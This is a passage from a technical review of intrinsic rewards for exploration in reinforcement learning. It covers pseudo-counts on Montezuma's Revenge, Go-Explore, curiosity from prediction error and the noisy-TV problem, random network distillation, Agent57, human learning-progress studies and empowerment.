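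Bellemare and colleagues kept this fast by shrinking each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey and using a simple model that predicts each pixel from its neighbours. The agent's bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the 0.01 limits the bonus to 0.5 when the pseudo-count N̂ is zero.

"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" tested pseudo-counts on the Atari game Freeway, using a chicken that waited for 250,000 frames, walked for 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose with later ones. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, where the chicken had been about 140,000 times, compared with 1,285 times on the far side. Both pseudo-counts were much smaller than the true counts, and the ratio between them didn't match the true ratio. They are still good enough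 to rank states by familiarity, which is most of what an exploration bonus needs.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer moves through rooms full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that getting the key takes about 70 decisions and that finishing the level requires visiting at least 15 rooms.

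Most agents at the time scored close to zero, including DQN, a neural network that had learned to play many other Atari games from the screen alone. The game was also useful to researchers because the number of rooms an agent reaches directly measures its exploration, even when its score is zero.

After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with the pseudo-count bonus had seen 15 rooms, and one without it had seen two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames. The second score was higher than any earlier agent's but below the human average of 4,753.

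This result also depended on a change Bellemare and colleagues made to the learning rule, which let a reward late in a game directly raise the value of much earlier actions. Without that change, the agent still explored many more rooms than one with no bonus, but its value estimates soon got worse, and so did its play. When they added a pseudo-count bonus to a different learning algorithm, that algorithm averaged only about 1,100 points at best after 200 million frames.

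How fast the bonus fades also matters. In 2009 Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus of β/N fades too fast to give the kind of guarantee that Strehl and Littman found for β/√N. After 100 visits, β/N is a tenth the size of β/√N. Bellemare and colleagues compared the two on 60 games using pseudo-counts, and β/√N did better overall by the end of training.

Researchers later proposed many other bonuses, often reporting record scores on Montezuma's Revenge. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced the simple density model with a neural network and got higher top scores on 52 of 57 games. But Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, suggest that much of the apparent progress came from better learning algorithms. When they tested several bonuses with the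 same agent and the same amount of training, the 2016 pseudo-counts did as well as the newer bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, scoring about 5,000 points.

Success on that game was also a poor predictor of success on other games. Taïga and colleagues found that on five of six hard games, the bonuses did no better than occasional random moves. On easy games, where the agent finds plenty of rewards without a bonus, pseudo-counts usually made it play worse.

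*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a newer way to estimate visit counts. It reports that on the standard game, a bonus based on these counts did about as well as random network distillation, a bonus based on prediction error. The count-based bonus did better when the game was less predictable, more often ignoring the agent's chosen action and repeating the previous one.

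### Returning before exploring

Uber's researchers thought that intrinsic rewards had two basic weaknesses. The first, which they called detachment, is that the agent can use up the rewards that lead to a place it hasn't finished exploring. Suppose it starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then happens to turn east and explores all of the eastern one. The unexplored half of the western maze would still give a bonus, but the path to it no longer does, and by now the agent may have forgotten the way.

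The other weakness, derailment, occurs when the random moves an agent makes to discover things disrupt its journey back to a promising place. If the route takes 300 exact moves and 1% of the agent's moves are random, the agent will complete it without a random move only about 5% of the time.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route it knows to each. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited or that recently led somewhere new. It goes back there without exploring on the way, which in a video game can be as simple as loading a saved position. From there it makes random moves, adding any new places to the archive and recording any better routes to old ones. Visit counts still help to decide where to go, but the agent no longer has to learn from a bonus that keeps changing.

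This first phase produces a list of moves that may fail if the game varies at all. In a second phase, Go-Explore therefore trains a neural network to follow the best routes reliably. Training starts near the end of a route, and the starting point moves back toward the beginning as the network improves.

In 2019 Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous record. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version by the same team that scored almost 7,000 on Pitfall. That game scatters 32 rewards over 255 rooms and has many small penalties, so ordinary agents learn to stand still or pace near the start.

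Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that got a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. Go-Explore quickly found ways to do it. An agent with a count-based bonus and the same definition of a new state never got the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its first phase. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. This is good evidence that a novelty bonus can fail even when the designers have chosen sensible states to count. However, Go-Explore had the large advantage of loading saved positions, which a physical robot cannot do. Its designers answer that robots often train in simulators anyway, and they also built a version that uses a learned policy to return to earlier positions.

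The highest recent scores still depend on saved positions. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run many copies of a game with mostly random moves. When the player in one copy dies, that copy restarts from the position of the copy with the highest score, and novelty breaks ties. After a second training phase like Go-Explore's, the agents averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall. Exploration failed when they removed the novelty signal, even though no agent was learning to maximise it.

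These games remain hard for agents that don't use saved positions. Lintunen and Machado's agent Wayfarer uses intrinsic rewards to learn reusable skills, such as moving left along ropes. It averaged 4,187 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, while DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns a world model, averaged 1,829. Neither agent scored above zero on Pitfall.

### Which states count as the same

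A rare state is not always worth learning about. In the game Pong, a distinctive green frame sometimes appears at the start of an episode, and Ostrovski and colleagues' density model assigned it a very low probability. A count-based bonus would reward the agent for seeing this frame, although it has nothing to do with playing well. A clock on the wall would be a bigger problem, because every new reading would make a familiar room look slightly different.

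One remedy is to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. Lintunen and Machado found that without such a filter, one of the main features their agent learned in Freeway followed the two slowest cars. When they trained the agent to pick out the information that reveals which action it took, the same feature followed the chicken it controls instead. The filter is useful in a game, but it would leave an agent with no reason to study things it cannot affect, such as the weather.

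Designers also have to decide how different two states must be to count separately. Go-Explore originally shrank each screen to 11 by 8 pixels and treated screens that then looked identical as one place. If the grouping is too fine, almost every frame becomes a new place and the archive grows too large to search, while a grouping that is too coarse merges the whole game into one place, with nothing to explore.

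How a program defines a place can matter more than the size of the bonus. When Uber's researchers defined a place by the explorer's position, room, level and keys, Go-Explore's average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 43,763 to 666,474. With a similar change, the later version averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. The scores improved because people told the program which features of the game matter. *TopoExplore* (2026) still defines places by level, room, keys and position in its experiments on the game.

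Using a density model involves the same choice, but less visibly. In the Freeway test, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side rose slightly while the chicken was waiting at the start, because the two scenes look partly alike. A screen on which the explorer holds a key may differ by only a few pixels from one on which he doesn't, although he needs the key to open a door. Bellemare and colleagues left open what should determine which states a model treats as similar.

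Curiosity is therefore harder to specify than the short formula β/√N suggests. The formula needs no knowledge of the task, but someone or something has to supply the states to count. A brain-like agent might get them from what it has already learned about the world, much as the monkeys' novelty-seeking seems to draw on a brain region that recognises objects.

The problem also arises in language models, where researchers have tried rewarding unusual lines of reasoning. *CDE* (2025) describes a test that turned each line of reasoning into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into the cells of a grid, and counted how often each cell came up. The lists clustered in neighbouring cells, so the counts distinguished poorly between different kinds of reasoning. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead bases the bonus on the model's internal representations, so what counts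 as new depends on what the model has learned to distinguish.

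## Rewarding prediction error, learning progress and information gain

A visit count records how often an agent has been somewhere, but not whether it can predict what happens there. Other curiosity bonuses use the agent's world model. Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991) proposed the simplest version in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, which rewards the agent whenever its world model makes a bad prediction. The agent then looks for situations that the model gets wrong. As the model learns from them, its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the agent moves on, which Schmidhuber compared to boredom.

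### Schmidhuber's correction

A situation stops rewarding the agent only if the agent's predictions about it can improve. In a second 1991 paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber pointed out that in a partly random world the agent will settle on whatever is most random, because its model keeps failing there and it keeps earning reward without learning anything.

The corrected version rewards improvement instead of error. A separate confidence network learns how large the world model's error tends to be in each situation. After every observation both networks learn, and the reward is

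r = expected error before learning − expected error after learning.

Researchers now call this learning progress. The reward is negative if the expected error goes up. Over time the agent learns to predict which actions tend to bring progress.

Schmidhuber tried this in a simulated world of 100 states that reacted to the agent partly at random and partly predictably. The world model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. But Schmidhuber did not test an agent with the original reward in this experiment, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the correction.

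To see how the two rewards differ, suppose an agent can listen to a constant tone, a long repeating pattern of high and low notes, or a sequence of notes chosen by tossing a fair coin. The agent's surprise at a note is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave that note. The table shows invented but plausible figures for the average surprise per note, in bits, over four hours with each source.

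| Source | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for surprise gets one bit per note from the coin forever. After an hour with the pattern, it would get only 0.6 bits per note from another hour, so it leaves for the coin and never finishes learning the pattern. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets the drop in surprise from one hour to the next. For the pattern, that reward is 0.4 bits, then 0.4, then 0.2, while for the coin and the tone it is zero. Once the agent knows the pattern, none of the three sources gives it any more reward, so it has a reason to look for something else.

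Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of compression. Storing 1,000 notes, each high or low, takes 1,000 bits. If the agent discovers that the notes repeat every ten, it can store ten notes and an instruction to repeat them, and its reward is the number of bits this saves. It cannot shorten a record of fair coin flips this way, and so gets no reward. In an overview of this work, Schmidhuber (2010) extends the theory to science, art, music and humour, but the experiment with 100 states is not evidence for claims that broad.

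### Predicting the agent's own actions

Learning progress proved hard to measure in more complicated worlds. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote that nobody had a practical way to measure it. They went back to rewarding prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict.

An agent that has to predict every pixel will never get bored of leaves moving in a breeze, because it can't predict where each leaf will be. Pathak and colleagues wanted it to ignore the leaves without anyone having to tell it what a leaf is. Their curiosity module does the following after each action:

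1. An encoder turns the screen before the action, s, and the screen after it, s′, into two short lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′). These numbers are the features.
2. An inverse model looks at both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder as well as the inverse model.
3. A forward model looks only at φ(s) and the action, and predicts the features of the next screen. Its prediction is φ̂(s′).
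4. The agent receives the reward r = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where η sets the size of the bonus.

The squared term in double bars is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. With two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) and a result of (0.6, 0.2) give a sum of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With η = 1, the reward is half of that, 0.125.

The encoder learns its features by guessing the agent's action, which favors information that helps with the guess over information that doesn't. For example, a change in the agent's position helps to show that it moved left, but the leaves are unrelated to what it did. Guessing the action also prevents a trivial solution. An encoder trained only to make the forward model's predictions easy could produce the same numbers for every screen, leaving no prediction error to reward.

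This method can miss things that matter to the agent but don't reveal its actions. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include anything that can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else. Features learned by guessing the agent's action may leave out an approaching car, because it may look the same whichever way the agent has just turned.

They tested the module in a version of the game Doom where the only reward from the game was for finding a vest somewhere in nine rooms. When agents started 270 steps from the vest, the one with the module soon learned the route and the one without it failed. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module got a perfect score in 66% of runs, while an agent whose curiosity was based on predicting raw pixels never succeeded. Each agent had only three runs, so the exact success rate means little. The module also still worked when white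 noise filled 40% of the agent's view, which made the pixel-predicting agent perform much worse.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It usually got no further than a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross. When Pathak and colleagues moved this agent to the third level, it did fairly well at first, but further training reduced its average distance from 319 to 98. It had reached a point it couldn't pass and could already predict everything up to there, so it stopped getting much of a bonus and its skills got worse.

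### The noisy-TV problem

A TV that the agent can operate is a harder test than the white noise in Doom, which the agent could not control. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent rewarded for prediction errors finds a TV showing random static and watches it forever.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. An agent with no curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The team then added a TV and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal reliably.

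Features learned by predicting the agent's action do not solve this problem. A new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has just changed the channel, so training encourages the encoder to keep that information. A better world model does not help either. Even a perfect model's average surprise equals the entropy of what it predicts. That is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 4.9 bits for a TV with 30 equally likely channels, so the agent will prefer the TV to the coin.

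The same problem can occur without a TV. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a prediction-error bonus on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the one it chose. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

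A model that is too simple to learn a pattern, or that lacks information it needs, will also keep making errors, even if the pattern isn't random. Whether something counts as noise therefore depends on the learner as well as the world.

Despite this, curiosity about prediction errors worked well in most of the 54 simulated environments in the large-scale study. The agents received no game score and no signal that a game had ended, yet agents using features learned by guessing actions outscored random play on 75% of the Atari games. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers use new things to see to guide players forward, so seeking novelty also tends to raise the score. This makes games a favorable test of curiosity, and there is less reason to expect novelty to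 lead to success in environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

### Measuring improvement

Learning progress gives the coin no reward in principle, but an agent has to estimate it from noisy results. The usual formula is

LP = average error in an earlier period − average error in a recent period.

Suppose the agent guesses coin tosses and compares its success rate on the last eight tosses with its rate on the eight before. Its true success rate stays at 50%, but the two measured rates will differ by about 20 percentage points on average. The agent will therefore often appear to be improving. Comparing longer periods reduces this noise but makes the agent slower to notice that it has started or stopped learning.

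Researchers disagree about how to reward an agent when its performance gets worse. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for rewarding the size of the change in either direction. A sudden drop in performance can be worth investigating because the rules may have changed. But if both gains and losses count as progress, random ones no longer cancel out, so the coin in the example above would give a steady reward of about 20 points. The agent might also get rewards by forgetting something and learning it again.

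The agent also has to decide which experiences to compare. If it groups the coin and the pattern together, it will see moderate progress on both. This resembles the problem of deciding which states count as the same. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that there is no standard way to calculate learning progress and that several different algorithms could fit the term.

A remedy that takes less computation is to estimate the noise directly and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes agents whose model predicts both the next observation and how much it is likely to vary. The reward is roughly the squared error minus the predicted variance, so static stops earning reward once the model has learned to expect large errors from it. In a small grid world, these agents explored almost as well with a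 noisy TV as without one, while agents with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer places with the TV. But the agent may give up too early, because a difficult pattern looks like noise until the model has learned it. If the model predicts a large variance for the pattern, the agent has no incentive to keep trying.

### Information gain and disagreement

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The agent gives a probability to each possible explanation m, and updates those probabilities when it observes something. The gain is

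IG = Σ p_new(m) log₂ [p_new(m)/p_old(m)].

Suppose an agent thinks that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it sees tails, it knows the coin is fair and gains 1 bit of information. If it sees heads, the probability of two heads rises to 2/3, and it gains only about 0.08 bits. The agent expects heads with probability 3/4, so the expected information gain from the toss is about 0.31 bits. Once the agent is sure that the coin is fair, further tosses change none of its beliefs and the information gain is zero, even though each outcome still has a surprise of 1 bit.

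Information gain handles noise better than the other formulas do, and theorists have used it to define idealised agents that seek only knowledge. *Decision, Inference, and Information* begins its short history of the approach with methods for designing informative experiments. Information gain is easy to compute when there are only two explanations of a coin to track, but it takes far more computation for a neural network, which can have millions of adjustable weights, because every combination of weights is a different explanation.

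Practical versions therefore approximate information gain. VIME, for example, keeps a range of plausible values for the weights of its world model and rewards the agent for narrowing that range. In the Doom task with the 270-step route, VIME raised one learning algorithm's average score from 26% to 46%, while Pathak's module raised another algorithm's average score from 0% to 100%. This is weak evidence that prediction error is the better reward, because the algorithms differed and the VIME figures came from another team.

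A rougher substitute is to train several world models, starting each from different random weights, and reward the agent where they disagree. With K models, the reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = (1/K) Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where f_k is the prediction of model k for action a in situation s, and f̄ is the average prediction. If three models put the chance of a high note at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the variance is 0.06 and the agent has a reason to listen. After enough tosses of the fair coin, all three will say 0.5. They agree that they don't know the answer, so the reward is zero. The cost grows with the number of models, however, and models with similar designs may share a blind spot. If all of them confidently make the same mistake, the agent gets no reward for discovering it.

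### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, avoids noise by asking the agent a question that always has the same answer. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has seen, and tries to produce the same numbers. The reward is its squared error:

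r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where x is the screen, f is the target network and f̂ is the predictor. The error is usually small for screens like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones.

The reward is a prediction error, but it does not depend on what happens next. It measures novelty, much as a pseudo-count does, and needs only one extra calculation per screen. For a coin on a table, the predictor soon learns the right numbers for heads and for tails, so the reward fades even though the next toss is still unpredictable.

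If the predictor learned to copy the target network on every possible input, the agent would get no reward for anything new. Burda and colleagues tested for this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, mixed with varying numbers of pictures of another digit. The fewer examples of the other digit it had seen, the larger its error on new pictures of that digit.

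On Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points after nearly two billion frames, well above the human average and the previous best of 3,700. It often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Even agents trained without the score found more than half of them. But RND averaged −3 on Pitfall, and on Solaris it did about as well as the same agent with no bonus.

A novelty bonus can also unintentionally make danger attractive to an agent. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often took risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suspect these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and so were rare in the agent's experience.

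The agent was also poor at long-term planning. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors, but opening other doors brings an immediate reward. The agent rarely saved the keys because it gave too little weight to new rooms it would reach much later.

RND only partly solves the noisy TV problem. A TV with a few channels becomes familiar, but one that shows new static every time may not. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent explored a maze while carrying a TV that it could watch at any time. RND gave its highest rewards for watching the TV, and the agent did no better than one with no curiosity bonus. The TV did less harm in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025). Its RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the TV as an agent that explored by trying to reach a goal, but the RND agent's success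 rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

RND's bonus fades as training goes on, so an agent can still abandon places it hasn't finished exploring, the problem that Uber's researchers called detachment. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, dealt with this by combining two kinds of novelty. Their agent stores each situation it meets in a memory that empties at the start of every game. The first part of the reward is about 1/√n, where n is roughly the number of similar situations in that memory. The second part, α, comes from RND and compares the situation with everything the agent has seen during training. The full reward is

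r = (1/√n) × α, with α kept between 1 and 5.

If the agent enters a room for about the fourth time in a game, the first part of the reward is 0.5. If the room is still unusual over the agent's lifetime, with α = 3, the reward is 1.5. Once the room is completely familiar, α falls to 1 and the reward is 0.5. The room becomes interesting again in the next game, so the agent never stops exploring.

Similarity depends on features learned by guessing the agent's action, as in Pathak's module. To show why these features matter, the team built mazes whose walls changed colour at random at every step. The agent with learned features explored each branch of a maze to its end, then turned back to try another. An agent with RND alone learned to avoid the walls, since hitting one ended the game, but it only moved back and forth between two squares because the changing colours provided enough novelty.

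A bonus that never fades keeps influencing the agent, so the team trained 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on curiosity, from 0 to 0.3. The curious policies explored, and the policy with a weight of 0 used what the network had learned to pursue only the game's score. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a version with only a curious policy averaged −9.4, while the full agent averaged 19.6 with curiosity turned off. This supports Byrnes's suggestion that designers could switch off a curiosity drive after it has served its purpose, at least when they plan for it during training. But on Breakout, the full agent scored well below a similar agent that had never been curious, perhaps because the curious policies still affected the shared network.

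The table gives average scores on six games where rewards are hard to find. The Never Give Up team ran the 2020 retest of RND, using a learning algorithm similar to their own and the same 35 billion frames.

| Game | Human | RND (2018) | RND (2020 retest) | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 8,152 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | −3 | −0.5 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 8,666 | 19,500 | 100,000 |
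| Venture | 1,188 | 1,859 | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 15,600 | 14,100 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 3,282 | 4,300 | 4,900 |

In the retest, RND did about as well as Never Give Up or better on most of these games, but Never Give Up was far ahead on Private Eye and Pitfall. It was the first agent to score on Pitfall without human demonstrations, saved positions or hints about the game.

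*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) is the successor to Never Give Up, which practised all 32 of its policies equally, although some games need much more exploration than others. Before each game, Agent57 picks a policy that has recently led to high scores. On several games it began with curious policies and later moved to ones that gave more weight to points.

Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate future points and future novelty. In a small test that shows why these can conflict, an agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room, and the game ends when the agent takes the coin. The agent should go straight to the coin to earn points, but it should visit every other square and avoid the coin to see as much as possible. When a single network had to learn both, a larger curiosity bonus made even the policy with no curiosity worse at getting the coin.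 Separate networks largely fixed this.

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed, for the last one, Skiing. Skiing was hard mainly because the agent learns its result only at the end of a run, so curiosity alone does not explain the record. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a follow-up agent that needs much less practice. On the game Alien, it averaged about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, compared with about 3,100 for Agent57 after a billion.

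### Do people follow learning progress?

Engineers were using learning progress long before there was good evidence that people use it too. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people do, using an online game with 382 players. On each turn, players chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately found out whether they were right.

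In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and in the third the food depended on two features together. In the fourth the food was random, like the fair coin. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, players made 250 more guesses on any families they liked. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

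The players preparing for a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, compared with 23% for the other players. Trying to learn seems to have made people more vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, perhaps because they took their mistakes as a sign that they needed more practice. Players given no goal slightly preferred the easiest family, but 52 of them still mastered all three learnable families.

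Ten and colleagues then modelled the appeal of each family as

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP.

Here PC is the share of correct answers in a player's last 15 guesses for that family, and LP is how much that share changed between the earlier and later guesses. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from player to player. This model fit the choices of more than 70% of players in each group better than a model with only PC or only LP, even after a penalty for the extra weight.

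Among players whose choices depended mostly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mostly sought out families where they made many mistakes. The progress-driven players were also less drawn to the random family, as the theory predicts. But nobody assigned players to these strategies, so following progress may not be what led to mastery. Someone who was starting to understand the third family would show progress on it, have a good reason to continue, and be likely to master it, whether or not progress guided their choices.

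The average weight on progress was also only slightly above zero, and the weights varied a lot between players. Some players apparently avoided families on which they were improving. The study is good evidence that progress affects people's choices, but not that most people seek it.

In a separate experiment, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore several environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*). People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more learning progress. When they left, their next choice depended on the progress they expected and how new the environment looked. Human curiosity seems to combine several signals that engineers have usually tried one at a time.

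### Methods in use now

RND is still one of the standard bonuses that researchers try to improve or beat, mostly because it is simple and needs little computation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes a version in which the target network's output is drawn at random from a normal distribution instead of being fixed. Researchers can then calculate how the bonus shrinks with experience if the outputs for different states are independent, which may not be true of states that look alike. Learning progress is more common where there is a manageable list of activities to choose from. Ten and colleagues mention that it is used to order training tasks for machine learning systems and to choose exercises for students.

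Researchers also describe rewarding language models for unusual output as curiosity, but *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues against the name. It defines a curious agent as one that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improves those predictions, chooses actions that should improve them further, and keeps what it has learned. An agent that is surprised by its own output meets none of these conditions. Schmidhuber is a co-author, and the definition follows the tradition that began with the 1991 papers. The definition would also exclude agents that only count how often they have visited each state, although the behavior of the monkeys that looked at new objects for no extra juice suggests that seeking novelty is part of curiosity in animals.

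## Rewarding control over the environment: empowerment

A toddler who flicks a light switch on and off may have nothing left to learn about it, so none of the bonuses described so far would reward the child for staying there. Empowerment would, because it rewards an agent for being able to affect what happens next. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a nearly universal reward that would spare designers from writing a new one for every task. The paper defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors, which is the most information the actions could carry into the agent's later observations.

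### Control measured in bits

As a formula, empowerment in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; O | s),

where A is a sequence of the agent's next n actions and O is what it observes afterwards. The mutual information I is the number of bits that knowing the actions would reveal about the observation. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, including at random, so E measures what the agent could do from s and not what it actually does.

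*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits this kind of information into two terms:

I(A; O | s) = H(O | s) − H(O | A, s).

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the agent's actions lead to many different outcomes. The second is the uncertainty that remains once you know which actions the agent took.

In a world without chance, the second term is zero and empowerment is log₂ of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) extends this to worlds with chance. Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can move one tile in any of four directions or stay still.

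| Position | Tiles within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |

Within two moves, the robot can reach 13 tiles from the open floor (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). A robot with this reward therefore moves away from the walls.

If the motor breaks and every command sends the robot to one of the five tiles at random, both terms are 2.32 bits and empowerment is zero. A surprise bonus would still give the robot 2.32 bits per move forever. A light switch that works correctly 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a reliable one. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore gains nothing from a noisy TV, but it gains 4.9 bits from a remote control that selects any of 30 channels, even if it has seen every channel many times.

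An agent can score high on empowerment through trivial kinds of control. Jacob Cannell (2022), who blogs about AI and neuroscience, points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an agent in a text-based world could get almost the maximum score from a command that repeats whatever it types. A robot could do well by standing in front of a mirror. The usual remedy is to measure control over the state of the world rather than over the agent's sensors.

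That does not guarantee useful control either. Ji and colleagues proved that in a world with a finite number of states, a more empowered agent has a better guaranteed ability to adapt to a task it didn't know about, if all kinds of task are equally likely. The guarantee fails if some kinds are more likely than others, or if the world is continuous. For example, a robot arm that can stop at a million distinguishable points within one millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, but may be unable to pick anything up.

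### Counting skills instead of actions

Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation. With five possible actions, there are almost 10 million sequences of ten moves. The agent needs to know where each one leads, then find the mixture of sequences that carries the most information, and repeat this for every state it might enter. Exact methods can do this in a small grid but not in a large world that the agent sees through a camera.

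Methods for approximating empowerment usually train a second network to guess the agent's actions from the outcome. If the guesses are good, the actions must have had recognisable effects. Imperfect guesses make the estimate of empowerment too low, so improving them brings the estimate closer to the true value.

The same idea led to skill discovery, in which an agent learns a set of distinguishable behaviours without any task. A typical version works as follows:

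1. The program picks a skill number z at random, for example from 1 to 8.
2. The agent acts for a while, using a policy that takes z as an input.
3. A classifier looks at where the agent started and where it went, and gives a probability q to the correct skill number.
4. The agent receives the reward log₂(q/p), where p is the probability of a correct guess by chance, here 1/8.

The reward is zero if the classifier does no better than chance, 2 bits if q is 1/2, and 3 bits if the classifier is certain and correct. The agent therefore learns to make each skill lead somewhere different. Cannell lists running, hopping and flipping among the movements that simulated bodies have learned from such rewards.

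Skill discovery teaches an agent to use its options, whereas a reward for empowerment sends it to places where it has many options. Ji and colleagues compare an agent seeking empowerment to a hiker who stays on a mountain top because many trails start there, and an agent learning skills to a hiker who walks down a different trail each time.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, combined them. One policy learns skills, and their average reward from a state is used to estimate that state's empowerment. A second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to move to states where it is high. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot walked to the middle of an arena and stayed there. When only the position of a ball counted, the robot went to the ball.

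The most interesting results come from Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. After a billion steps of training, the agents typically unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards. They avoided or killed zombies, since dying would end their control over the environment, and early in training they learned to build shelters. Agents rewarded just for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft more complex things.

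However, the team had counted only control over the agent's inventory, because an agent that valued control over its own health might practise making itself ill. Being able to change the inventory in many ways is close to having materials and tools, so it is less surprising that the agents collected them. As with visit counts, much depends on what the designers choose to measure.

### Which rewards suit which worlds

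In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared empowerment with five other intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain. Their simulated agents explored worlds of about 100 states, made of corridors and rooms. Some worlds had a "sink" room that was easy to fall into, some had a "source" room with exits to many distant places, and some had a room where actions often led to a random neighbouring state. They measured how quickly each agent found every state, how accurate its map became, and how evenly it spread its visits.

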